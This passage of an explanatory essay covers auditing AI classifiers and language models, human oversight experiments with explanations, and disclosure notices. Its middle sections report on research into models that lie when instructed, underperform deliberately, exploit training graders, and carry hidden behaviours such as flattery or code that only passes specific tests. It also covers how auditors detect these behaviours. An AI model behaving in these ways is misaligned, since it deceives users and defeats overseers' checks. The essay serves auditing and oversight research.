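Here x is the layer's activations and b is a constant. Each v<sub>i</sub> is a fixed direction, called a feature, and f<sub>i</sub> is how strongly that feature is present in a given text. Most of the f<sub>i</sub> are zero for any one text. The remainder ε is what the features don't capture, which was 1 to 15 percent of the variation in the activations. The autoencoder is trained without concept labels, so people work out afterwards what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it.

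The researchers tried this on a classifier with a known bias:

1. They took biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so that gender predicted the label perfectly.
2. They trained a classifier on these biographies, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model.
3. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the right answers by approximating what would happen if it were set to zero. This produced a list of 67 features.
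4. They read the texts that activated each feature most and looked at the words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to a person's profession. Some of these promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.
5. They set those 55 features to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

In the table, the gender column shows how often the output matched the person's gender instead of the profession. On the balanced test, 50 percent means the output reveals nothing about gender. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

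| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The retraining used the same biased biographies, yet the repaired classifier performed almost as well as one trained on balanced data. Removing individual neurons worked much less well. Even when the team used the balanced data to choose the 55 neurons most responsible for the bias, removing them raised accuracy for the worst-performing group to only 41.5 percent.

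An auditor with query access could have found this bias with less effort by submitting a few biographies of male nurses. But she would have had to think of gender, and queries alone would not have repaired the classifier. It is less clear whether the features would have helped someone who did not suspect gender, because the researchers had planted the bias and knew what it was when they judged which features were irrelevant. The method also requires a sparse autoencoder for the model being audited, which takes a lot of compute to train, and Pythia-70M is tiny by current standards.

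Much depends on the autoencoder. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) later repeated the experiment with autoencoders specialized for a particular subject. Accuracy for the worst group after removal rose from 76.0 to 88.5 percent, though retraining reduced the difference to half a point. In a second set of results from the paper, accuracy for the worst group reached only 48.6 percent with general features, compared with 78.8 percent with specialized ones. An auditor relying on the general features there would have removed only part of the bias, and without balanced test data she might not have noticed.

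### The case for more than queries

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors should have access to a model's internals, as well as its training data, code and documentation. They object to relying on queries because queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out without further assumptions, and because an owner who knows the tests can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. They add that when a system combines a model with filters on its inputs or outputs, queries cannot test the model separately.

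An auditor who has a model's weights can search for failures instead of guessing where they are. She can compute the gradient to find out how to change an input to push the model toward a wrong answer, whereas several black-box attacks have to estimate the same gradient from many queries. She can also retrain the model slightly to see whether it has harmful abilities that its developers suppressed but did not remove.

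Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. An auditor who can only query the model can only collect conversations and look for signs of this, but one with access to its activations can train a probe on them to tell whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no probe can do so, the model has no information about the user's politics to adapt its answers to.

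That would be good evidence, but an auditor will seldom get it. A capable language model probably represents a user's stated politics in order to follow the conversation, so the probe would usually succeed, and the auditor would still have to find out whether the information affects the answers. If the probe failed, a larger one might succeed. The paper bases its case on existing research on particular techniques and does not measure how much additional access improves an audit.

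### What owners fear

Owners object that internals contain trade secrets. A leaked model could help competitors or people who want to misuse it. In October 2026, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators working inside their offices might take proprietary information to rivals, according to two people familiar with talks between AI companies and outside evaluators. One of them said one proposed remedy was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Another person pointed out that an evaluator may need the information a company considers secret in order to judge the risk.

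Another objection is that access can expose personal or sensitive information. But as Goyal, Cen and Ho note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), outsiders can also use ordinary queries to extract training data and reconstruct some characteristics of a model. Refusing access to internals therefore reduces these risks but doesn't remove them.

Casper and colleagues think owners can manage the risk of leaks. An owner could run the auditor's analyses on its own servers and return only the results, much as Amsterdam did for the journalists who tested its welfare model. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, as nuclear inspectors do on site, or sign confidentiality agreements like those of financial auditors. The first option is harder than it sounds because some combinations of weights and activations would let an auditor reconstruct the model.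 Casper and colleagues also point out that AI companies regularly hire one another's researchers, so employees may be a bigger source of leaks than auditors.

Google, by contrast, claimed while lobbying the European Union over its AI law in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, and gave input/output audits as an example. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Source code is also a poor test of whether access to internals helps in general, because reading a neural network's code may reveal little about what its weights have learned.

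Some evaluators want much more than temporary access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for the same access as employees, though Apollo hopes to do such work itself. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the agreements but judges that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

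### An experiment that varied access, queries and computing

If granting access has drawbacks, it matters how much access improves an audit and whether more queries could replace it. Goyal and colleagues tested both questions on three audit tasks. For each task, they trained probes to do the auditor's job and varied how much of the model the probe could access, how many queries it could make, and how large the probe was.

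| | Gap between groups | Answer from another input | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models |
| Queries or transcripts | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 for each language model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
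| Measure of success | Average error of the estimated gap | AUC | AUC |

The small classifiers take five numbers as input and output a yes or no. The researchers trained each one on its own artificial data. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the yes or no. The next level added the raw score behind the answer. Further levels added the activations of the three hidden layers, starting with the one closest to the output. The researchers ran every combination of access, queries and probe size 64 times with different random seeds.

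One task was to estimate a classifier's demographic parity gap. The probe was trained on 1,155 classifiers with known gaps and tested on 253 new ones. More access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03 (1 to 3 percentage points), while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probes were reasonably large.

This is what one would expect, because the auditor can calculate the gap from the outputs alone, and her main problem is having too few of them. With 100 queries divided equally between two groups and approval rates near one half, subtracting one approval rate from the other gives an estimate with a standard error of 10 percentage points, and hidden activations do little to reduce that error.

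The benefit of larger probes is less informative about real audits. In the main version of the experiment, the summary of 100 queries contained 5,450 numbers, mostly distances between pairs of queries. The smallest probes had too few parameters to process these numbers properly, but someone who just subtracts the two approval rates needs almost no computing power.

The experiment also tested only a narrow form of access. The probe used activations from a limited number of queries but not the model's weights. An auditor with a copy of the whole model would have no limit on queries and could run it on as many applicants as she had data for, as Lighthouse Reports did with Rotterdam's model.

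**Detecting an answer that belongs to another input.** In the second task, a dishonest owner answers a query about one person with the model's output for somebody else. For example, if the auditor asks about an applicant whom the model would refuse, the owner finds a similar applicant whom the model approves with about the same confidence, and reports that approval instead. The probe has to tell such answers from honest ones on classifiers it has not seen before.

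When the probe saw only the model's yes or no answers, its AUC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. "Approve" is a plausible answer for almost anybody, and only someone who already knew the model could tell that it was wrong for a given applicant. Adding the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input added 0.05. With all of these, the average AUC was about 0.69, which is still far from reliable. Using more than about 100 queries per model improved the results little.

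The layer closest to the input probably helps because it still contains details of the person the model processed. Later layers discard much of this detail in producing a yes or no. Something is wrong if the auditor submitted a low income but the activations look like those for a high earner.

The owner in this test swaps the applicant but reports that applicant's activations truthfully. An owner could also invent the activations, although Goyal and colleagues think it would be harder to fake several layers convincingly than a single answer. An auditor with the weights would not need a probe. She could run the applicant through the model and compare the results, provided the owner had given her the model it actually uses.

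**Detecting lies.** The third task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asks whether a statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The probe gets the question and the reply but not the instructions.

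| What the probe can see | AUC, 100 transcripts | AUC, 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer were slightly more useful than 3,000 without any. Nearly all the benefit came from the first hidden layer made available to the probe, the one closest to the output. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the AUC, and probe size made little difference. The benefit varied widely between models, however. Full access added 0.21 to the AUC for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, where the text of the reply alone gave an AUC of 0.91. For Mistral, extra transcripts could also make up for the missing hidden layers.

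These figures may overstate what internals add, because the text-only probe was weak. It received compressed word counts from the question and the reply. Every lie in this dataset is a wrong answer to a question with a known answer, so an auditor who looked up the facts could catch many of them from the reply alone. Internals would be more valuable where nobody can easily check the answer.

The probes did much worse on new kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new kinds included denying knowledge of something when a user announced a harmful purpose, and choosing a different answer than the model would give without such pressure. On this last kind, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Extra transcripts slightly worsened the average results on new lies whenever the probes had access to hidden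 layers.

A likely explanation is that the probe had learned a shortcut. In the training transcripts, a model lied only when instructed to deceive, so a probe could do well by recognizing traces of those instructions in the activations. Llama's results fit this, since its probe kept most of its accuracy on the one new kind of lie in which the instructions can also tell the model to lie. A probe is itself a learned classifier, so the auditor has to test it on cases unlike its training data, just as she would test the model she is auditing.

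### How far small artificial models are a guide

Each of the small classifiers has five inputs and 865 weights, and many of the probes used to examine them were larger. Rotterdam's welfare model had 315 inputs. Some findings depend more on these sizes than others do.

The result for group gaps should carry over to other classifiers, because it follows from the definition of the gap. A classifier with 315 inputs still gives a yes or no, and the uncertainty of a random sample does not depend on how the classifier reached its answers. The result for swapped answers is less certain to carry over. The first hidden layer in these classifiers has 32 activations for five inputs, which is ample room to preserve the applicant's details. Another design might lose those details earlier or keep them until later, so an access rule based on this experiment might specify the wrong layer.

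The probes also had an advantage that few auditors would have. In the first two tasks, the researchers trained them on more than a thousand classifiers built in the same way as the test cases. An auditor of a bank's credit model would not have a thousand versions of it with known faults, and would have to build imitations that might not resemble the real one.

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that three tasks cannot represent all audits, and that other methods might do better with the same resources. Their results still justify rejecting a single access requirement for every audit. A regulator who wants to measure approval gaps should ask for more queries, while one who suspects false answers has good reason to ask for internals.

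### Blind audits of language models

Those experiments always used a probe to look for a known fault. A blind exercise in 2025 was closer to a real investigation. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a language model without telling them its hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the way its training graded answers instead of answering well. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues add that access to the model's weights and training data led to success, while the team that could only send queries failed.

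This is suggestive, but only one team had query access. If access had made no difference and one of the four teams had failed at random, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be this one. The exercise also cannot separate the benefit of the weights from that of the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite another exercise from 2025, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

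Human teams are hard to recruit, and a team that already knows the answer cannot repeat a blind test. AuditBench therefore uses an AI investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that it would not readily admit to. One version favored Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another invented citations about AI safety. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one other tool. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them described the behavior. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

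With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tools did not use internals:

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The investigator chooses the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |

For these results, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for each tool. Without that help, the tools did no better than chat. All three require more than a normal chat window, so an outsider with an ordinary customer account might not be able to use them.

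Letting the model write the user's messages worked especially well for a version that gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company. The model invented users who said they worked there, so the investigator posed as staff from different companies and found the behavior in up to 15 of 16 runs. None of the tools that used the model's internals helped in this case.

Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but did worse than chat alone on the hardest ones. One tool added a direction for honesty to the activations, and success fell to 22.3 percent overall. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these.

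Sparse autoencoder features, the kind that had repaired the occupation classifier, helped little overall. They did help with a model that argued against AI regulation, raising the investigator's successes from 1 to 8 of 16 runs. Features about regulation and criticism of government led the investigator to ask about AI policy. Two of the black-box tools reached 15 of 16 on the same model. In another case, the hidden behavior was writing code that only passes particular tests, and the features pointed to the closely related topic of competitive programming. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and programming and missed the behavior.

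So the investigator needed both to have the evidence and to form the right hypothesis from it. A more capable investigator, or an experienced person, might get more from the same features. The comparison could also overstate how well every tool works, since the researchers implanted each behavior with narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops during ordinary training.

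The successful human auditors had the training data, but the investigator in AuditBench did not. That could explain much of the difference between the two exercises. To test this, researchers would have to give some auditors the weights without the data and others the data without the weights.

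## Experiments with people, and the case for inspectable models

An auditor may have weeks to study a classifier, but the doctor, recruiter or caseworker who receives its output usually has minutes. That person may be the last one who can stop a bad result, and many safeguards depend on them to notice when an output makes no sense and overrule it. Researchers have tested whether people do this better when they can see the classifier's logic or an explanation of the output.

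### A readable formula for apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighborhood. Most of them had help from a linear model. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight features. Some people saw the formula, with the dollar value it gave each feature, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone who had the model's help saw the same prediction for almost every apartment, so any difference in their behavior came from the presentation.

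The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. Everyone practiced on ten apartments, learned their true prices, and then moved on to twelve new apartments. For each new apartment, participants with a model guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice when the model was wrong. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom.

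People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood how it worked. But on the three-bathroom apartment, which was invented and had no true price, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who saw none. The other trap was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. People who saw a formula made larger errors on it than people who did not, and people with no model at all made the smallest errors. On ordinary apartments the model improved people's estimates, though on average they would have done better by copying its price.

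A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave similar results. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before they learned about the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some people saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula were again worse at correcting its mistakes, but with the warning there was no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, meaning that people busy with the formula's numbers overlooked the odd apartment.

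The researchers designed the traps by looking at the formula, which put a very high value on bathrooms, so they knew which apartments it would get wrong. Seeing the formula helped them find this fault, though it hindered people who were trying to price an apartment.

### Heat maps and a biased model

The participants in those experiments were laypeople who got at most a few dollars, however well they did. Clinicians have more knowledge and more reason to be careful. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, as described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

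According to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), clinicians first saw two cases without AI and then six with it. In three of the six, the predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these models gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-rays.

Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73 percent of the time. Adding the reported changes to that figure gives the following accuracy:

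| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Deliberately biased | 61.7% | 64.0% |

Healthcare Dive reports that the 2.3-point gain from adding heat maps to the biased models was not statistically significant. Even if that gain is real, it recovers only a fifth of the loss.

The heat maps had revealed the fault. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. To use this information, a clinician had to notice that the colored area lay outside the lungs, work out that the model was responding to age, and disregard its prediction. Nearly 67 percent of the participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased, so many of them had little reason to look for bias. A written statement that the model relied on the patient's age might have worked better, and the researchers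 suggested trying text.

### The cost of checking

Explanations have sometimes helped people catch errors. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked 731 people to find the exits of mazes with the help of a simulated AI. They measured overreliance, or how often people agree with an AI when it is wrong. Explanations made no difference on easy mazes but reduced overreliance on harder ones, and the reduction was larger when the explanations were easy to follow. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

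Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. Suppose a person earns $1 for solving a maze correctly, and the AI is wrong one time in five. If checking always exposes a mistake, it gains her 20 cents on average. She will check if an explanation makes checking easy enough that she would do it for 5 cents, but not if checking is as much work as solving the maze herself and she would want 30 cents to do that.

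By the same reasoning, if the AI is wrong only one time in a hundred, checking gains her one cent, and even the easy check is no longer worth the trouble. There is some evidence that people behave this way. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an AI that was right 85 percent of the time did worse than those whose AI was right 75 percent of the time, and spent less time on each decision.

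How easily people can check an answer depends on the task. Anyone can test a suggested way out of a maze by tracing it. There is no such test for a predicted apartment price, and a heat map shows a doctor which parts of an image influenced the model, but she still has to make the diagnosis herself. In the last two cases, an explanation describes the classifier without making its answer easier to verify.

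Examples may help more, because they give a person something to compare with the case she is judging. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a study by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts classified tabular data and text. Only those who saw similar past cases performed better overall. In the tabular task, people who saw which features mattered did worse than the control group.

Researchers have also tried to get people to think harder, for example by making them wait before seeing an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which such measures reduced people's agreement with wrong predictions but also with correct ones. Participants did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

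Expertise does not reliably protect people either. In Dell'Acqua's study, more experienced recruiters did better with the weaker AI and worse with the stronger one. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports more encouraging results from two experiments in which domain experts could delegate each prediction task to an AI. Those who had first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately, and delegated more often and more effectively. An explanation before the work begins may therefore be more useful than one attached to every output.

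### What explanations do on average

The most recent meta-analysis suggests that explanations usually add little. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People with an AI and explanations did better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people with an AI alone, a comparison that covered 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller still. The type of explanation made no significant difference across studies. This appears to conflict with the result of Chen and colleagues, but a comparison across studies with different tasks and participants could easily miss a difference that appears within one study.

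Results in medicine are similarly mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counts 13 studies of performance, of which five found that explanations helped, six found no effect and two found harm. In one study covered by *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 percent accuracy on their own, 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also had heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

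Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how well people catch errors. Suppose a classifier is right in 90 of 100 yes/no cases, and a caseworker accepts 80 percent of its correct outputs and 40 percent of its wrong ones. She catches six of the ten errors and decides 72 + 6 = 78 cases correctly. A persuasive explanation then makes her 10 percentage points more likely to accept any output, right or wrong. She now decides 81 + 5 = 86 cases correctly, so the explanation would look successful in a study that measured only accuracy, even though she catches five errors instead of six.

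*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar effect on reliance, but without a meaningful gain in average accuracy. People who saw only predictions had some sense of which ones to trust, and followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones. Explanations written by a language model made people follow both kinds more often, and agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with correct ones. Fluent explanations, which language models make easy to produce, may therefore weaken human oversight.

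Some study designs cannot detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all of the AI's advice in the study was correct, so there were no errors to catch. Asking users whether an explanation helped is also no substitute for measuring whether it did. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs. The doctors' reports of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations changed their prescriptions.

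### The case for inspectable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for high-stakes decisions, organizations should use models that people can read instead of trying to explain ones they can't. Her two main claims are that readable models are usually about as accurate and that explanations of unreadable ones are unreliable.

The accuracy claim concerns structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as age or income. When Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods they tried on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1 percent. The team gained much more by using the results to find and correct mistakes in the data. Rudin also cites a list of three rules, based mainly on age and past crimes, that predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. This suggests that the complexity of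 COMPAS adds little, though it does not show that the rules are good enough to decide who goes to prison.

Other comparisons on tabular data mostly agree with her. The readable pneumonia and readmission models did about as well as the hard-to-read tree-based models. Buijsman cites four studies from 2020 to 2022 that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. None of them covers models released since, so an owner who wants to use a newer uninspectable model should compare it with a good readable one on the owner's data. Even a small loss of accuracy can matter, since one percentage point means 1,000 more wrong results for a hospital that screens 100,000 people.

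Even eight features can be too many for people to follow. Participants who saw the eight-feature price formula predicted the model's output less accurately than those in the other groups and made larger errors on ordinary apartments.

Rudin's claim is weaker for images and free text. A single pixel has no useful meaning, so people could not judge a formula that gave each pixel a weight, even though it would be easy to calculate. She acknowledges that deep neural networks brought major gains in computer vision, and proposes building some interpretability into them, such as by having them compare new cases with known ones. A readable text classifier could give each word a weight, but it would lose the word order that distinguishes "infection, no cancer" from "cancer, no infection." One compromise is to have a network measure something, such as tumor size, and pass the measurement to a readable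 model. People could then check the final decision rule but not how the network arrived at the measurement.

Her second claim is that an explanation of an uninspectable model cannot be completely faithful, because a perfectly faithful one would be the model itself. If a simple substitute agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it misrepresents the model the other 10 percent, and the user may not know when. This is a good reason to distrust a substitute presented as a description of the whole model, but it does not apply to every explanation. Suppose Dana, the loan applicant with an income of $2,000, is told that the lender would have approved her at $3,000. That explanation is incomplete but exactly true, and one query can confirm it.

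Complexity also makes ordinary mistakes more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, and Rudin notes that if staff mistype 1 percent of them, most forms will contain an error. With 130 inputs, the share is 1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>, or about 73 percent. A judge who can read the model can at least see which inputs matter and check those.

The experiments with people support only part of the case for inspectable models. They give little reason to think that a caseworker will catch more errors if she can see the formula. There is stronger evidence that inspection helps developers and auditors look for faults before anyone uses the model, as it helped the researchers who found the asthma rule and those who designed the apartment traps. Even they can miss problems, though. Amsterdam's welfare model was readable, but the city did not foresee that its bias would change direction in the live pilot.

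### Reliability without understanding

Other writers think demonstrated reliability is enough. Buijsman summarizes the argument of the ethicist Alex John London, who points out that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they work. If a hospital chose a less accurate classifier because it was easier to explain, some patients would go undiagnosed and others would have unnecessary tests. London therefore rejects putting explainability ahead of accuracy in fields where people do not understand the underlying causes.

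The comparison with medicines is fair, but it sets a higher standard than most classifiers have met. Trials of a medicine measure what happens to patients who receive it, which a classifier's accuracy on past records does not. The hypothetical tumor model, for example, became more accurate as it led to more deaths. London's reasoning would support an uninspectable classifier that had improved patients' outcomes in a randomized trial, but it gives much less support to one with only a high AUC.

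Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a similar view called computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them. Reliability depends on test accuracy, but also on how people built and maintained the system and whether its outputs make sense to experts. Buijsman gives the example of a system that predicts criminality from photographs of faces. It might score well on a test, but it would fail this standard because experts know that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality.

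That example is easy because everyone can see that the input is a face. The pneumonia networks are a harder case because experts would have objected to the asthma pattern but could not see it in the networks. Applying Durán and Jongsma's standard can therefore require knowledge of a model's logic that they consider unnecessary.

*AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) compares using opaque AI with trusting a specialist. A patient can reasonably follow a doctor's advice without understanding all the reasoning behind it, so Ross argues that opacity may be acceptable where people can establish trust in other ways. But a patient who doubts her doctor can ask another doctor to go through the reasoning, and a second expert often can't do that with an inscrutable classifier.

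### Buijsman's reply

Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter, but argues that accuracy is still a poor guide to them. A person usually makes the final decision and may follow the classifier too much or too little. In one study he cites, an AI was right 86 percent of the time about whether hotel reviews were deceptive. People were right 53.9 percent of the time with its help and 55.5 percent without it, because they usually kept their first answer when the AI disagreed.

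He adds that organizations need reasons to correct mistakes. A person who thinks a decision rests on bad reasoning can hardly argue against it without knowing the reasoning, and developers find it harder to prevent a mistake from recurring if they cannot tell what caused it. The cases of nH Predict and the Arkansas care formula give this some support, since appeals and lawsuits did much to expose their problems. But the main obstacles in those cases were secrecy and inadequate notice, which a readable model would not have removed.

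The hotel study could also support the opposite conclusion. If people make an accurate classifier's results worse, its owner might do better by removing the people. That would be reasonable for sorting hotel reviews, where the owner just wants the right label. It is riskier where a correct output may still be unwanted, because such an output would count toward the 86 percent as a success and nobody would be there to object to it.

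A larger difficulty for Buijsman is that most experiments have found little or no benefit from explanations. He answers that the explanations in those studies probably failed to produce understanding, since people who saw them were no better at predicting what the system would do. The apartment experiments count against this answer. People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly better at predicting what the model would do, but no better at catching its large mistakes. By his test they understood the model, but they did not notice that the case in front of them was unusual.

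He grants that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, there is no outcome-based argument for replacing it with a less accurate system that people can explain. He also gives reasons that do not depend on outcomes, such as people's ability to plan their lives and speak up for their own interests. These reasons apply even if a caseworker doesn't use an explanation, because the applicant might use it.

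His practical proposal is to give uninspectable classifiers jobs in which nobody has to approve or reject their verdicts:

- A system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests which tests to run. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from the test results.
- In breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI examine each scan independently, and a patient gets further tests if either raises a concern.
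- A health insurer's classifier approves straightforward claims. An employee decides the rest without seeing an AI recommendation.

The third apartment experiment gives this approach some support, because the formula did not mislead people who formed their own opinion first. The town refused Amira's care payment under four reasonable rules. Under the insurer's design, a person would have decided her case, but that would have helped her only if the employee could depart from the rules. An employee who had to apply all four would have refused her too, and could have explained exactly why.

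## What should be disclosed, and what disclosure has achieved

An organization that cannot explain its classifier's logic can still disclose almost everything else. It can tell people that it uses a classifier, what the classifier is for, which label it predicts, what data it learned from, how often it is wrong about different groups, and who has tested it and what access they had. It can also admit that nobody can follow the logic. People chose the purpose, the label and the data, so the organization or its supplier can describe them however complicated the model is.

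### Who needs to know what

People need different parts of this information, depending on what they can do about the classifier.

| Disclosure | Who needs it most | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier is in use | The person affected | Ask what part it played, and appeal |
| Its purpose | The public | Object to the purpose, or notice when the owner adds a new one |
| Its label, and how that differs from the purpose | The operator and the auditor | Recognize cases where the label misleads, and check the scores against a better measure |
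| Its data | The auditor | Look for people or periods that are missing |
| Error rates by group | The public and the auditor | Ask the owner to justify a difference |
| Past tests, and the access the testers had | The operator and the public | Judge how much the tests prove |
| Its logic cannot be followed | The operator | Look for independent reasons before relying on the output |

A statement of how a classifier's label differs from its purpose is probably the most useful disclosure for its length. A triage nurse who knew that the pneumonia model predicted deaths among patients who had received the usual care could infer that a low score did not make it safe to send a patient home. An auditor who knew that a hospital's classifier predicted cost would know to compare its scores with how ill the patients were.

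Operators can also get too much information. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing the formula could make people worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, unless a short warning came with it. Developers often publish a model card, which describes a model's intended uses, data and test results. That suits an auditor or a buyer, but a caseworker with a few minutes per case probably needs a sentence on which cases the classifier tends to get wrong.

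### A notice for a refused applicant

Suppose one lender has already refused Dana, and she applies to another that uses a neural network. The second lender also refuses her and sends this notice. All the figures in this example are invented.

> 1. A computer model refused your application. No employee reviewed it.
> 2. We use the model to avoid lending to people who cannot afford the repayments.
> 3. The model predicts whether a borrower will miss three payments within two years. Some people who can afford a loan miss payments, and some who cannot afford it keep paying by going without other things.
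> 4. The model learned from 80,000 loans that we made between 2019 and 2023. We do not know whether the people we refused would have repaid.
> 5. We tested the model on 10,000 later loans. It would have refused 12 of every 100 borrowers who repaid. Among those who repaid, it would have refused 20 of every 100 borrowers under 30 and 10 of every 100 older borrowers.
> 6. An outside firm tested the model in March 2026 by sending it made-up applications. The firm did not examine the model's inner workings or check whether its predictions came true.
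> 7. Nobody, including our staff, can follow how the model reaches a result.
> 8. Your income was too low for this loan. With a monthly income of $2,600 instead of $2,000, and no other change, the model would have approved you.
> 9. You can ask an employee to decide your application again within 30 days. The employee may overrule the model.

The notice opens with the model's role because Dana cannot question a classifier if she doesn't know it was used. Whether an employee reviewed the result also matters legally, since some European rights apply only to fully automated decisions.

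The next two lines show the purpose and the label together. Dana can now argue that missed payments are a poor measure of what she can afford, since she may have missed payments in the past because an employer paid her late.

In the line about data, the lender admits a gap that most lenders have. Lenders can see whether applicants repay only after lending to them, so the records used to train a model contain little evidence about the kinds of people they used to turn away. The error rates have the same weakness, because the lender could test the model only on people who had received loans.

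In the test, 9,000 borrowers repaid, of whom 1,800 were under 30. The model would have refused 360 of these younger borrowers and 720 of the others, or 1,080 in all. The notice gives the rate by age because the lender knows everyone's age. The lender probably could not do the same for race in the United States, where lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages.

The account of the outside test includes a sentence on what the firm left out. Without it, Dana might reasonably assume that an expert had checked whether the model works.

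Even though nobody can follow the model, the lender can tell Dana which income would have been enough by resubmitting her application with higher incomes. If the lender retrains the model before Dana finds a better-paid job, $2,600 may no longer be enough, so a fair lender would either honor the figure for a time or give it an expiry date.

The final line is worth little unless the employee can depart from the model's result.

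### What European law requires

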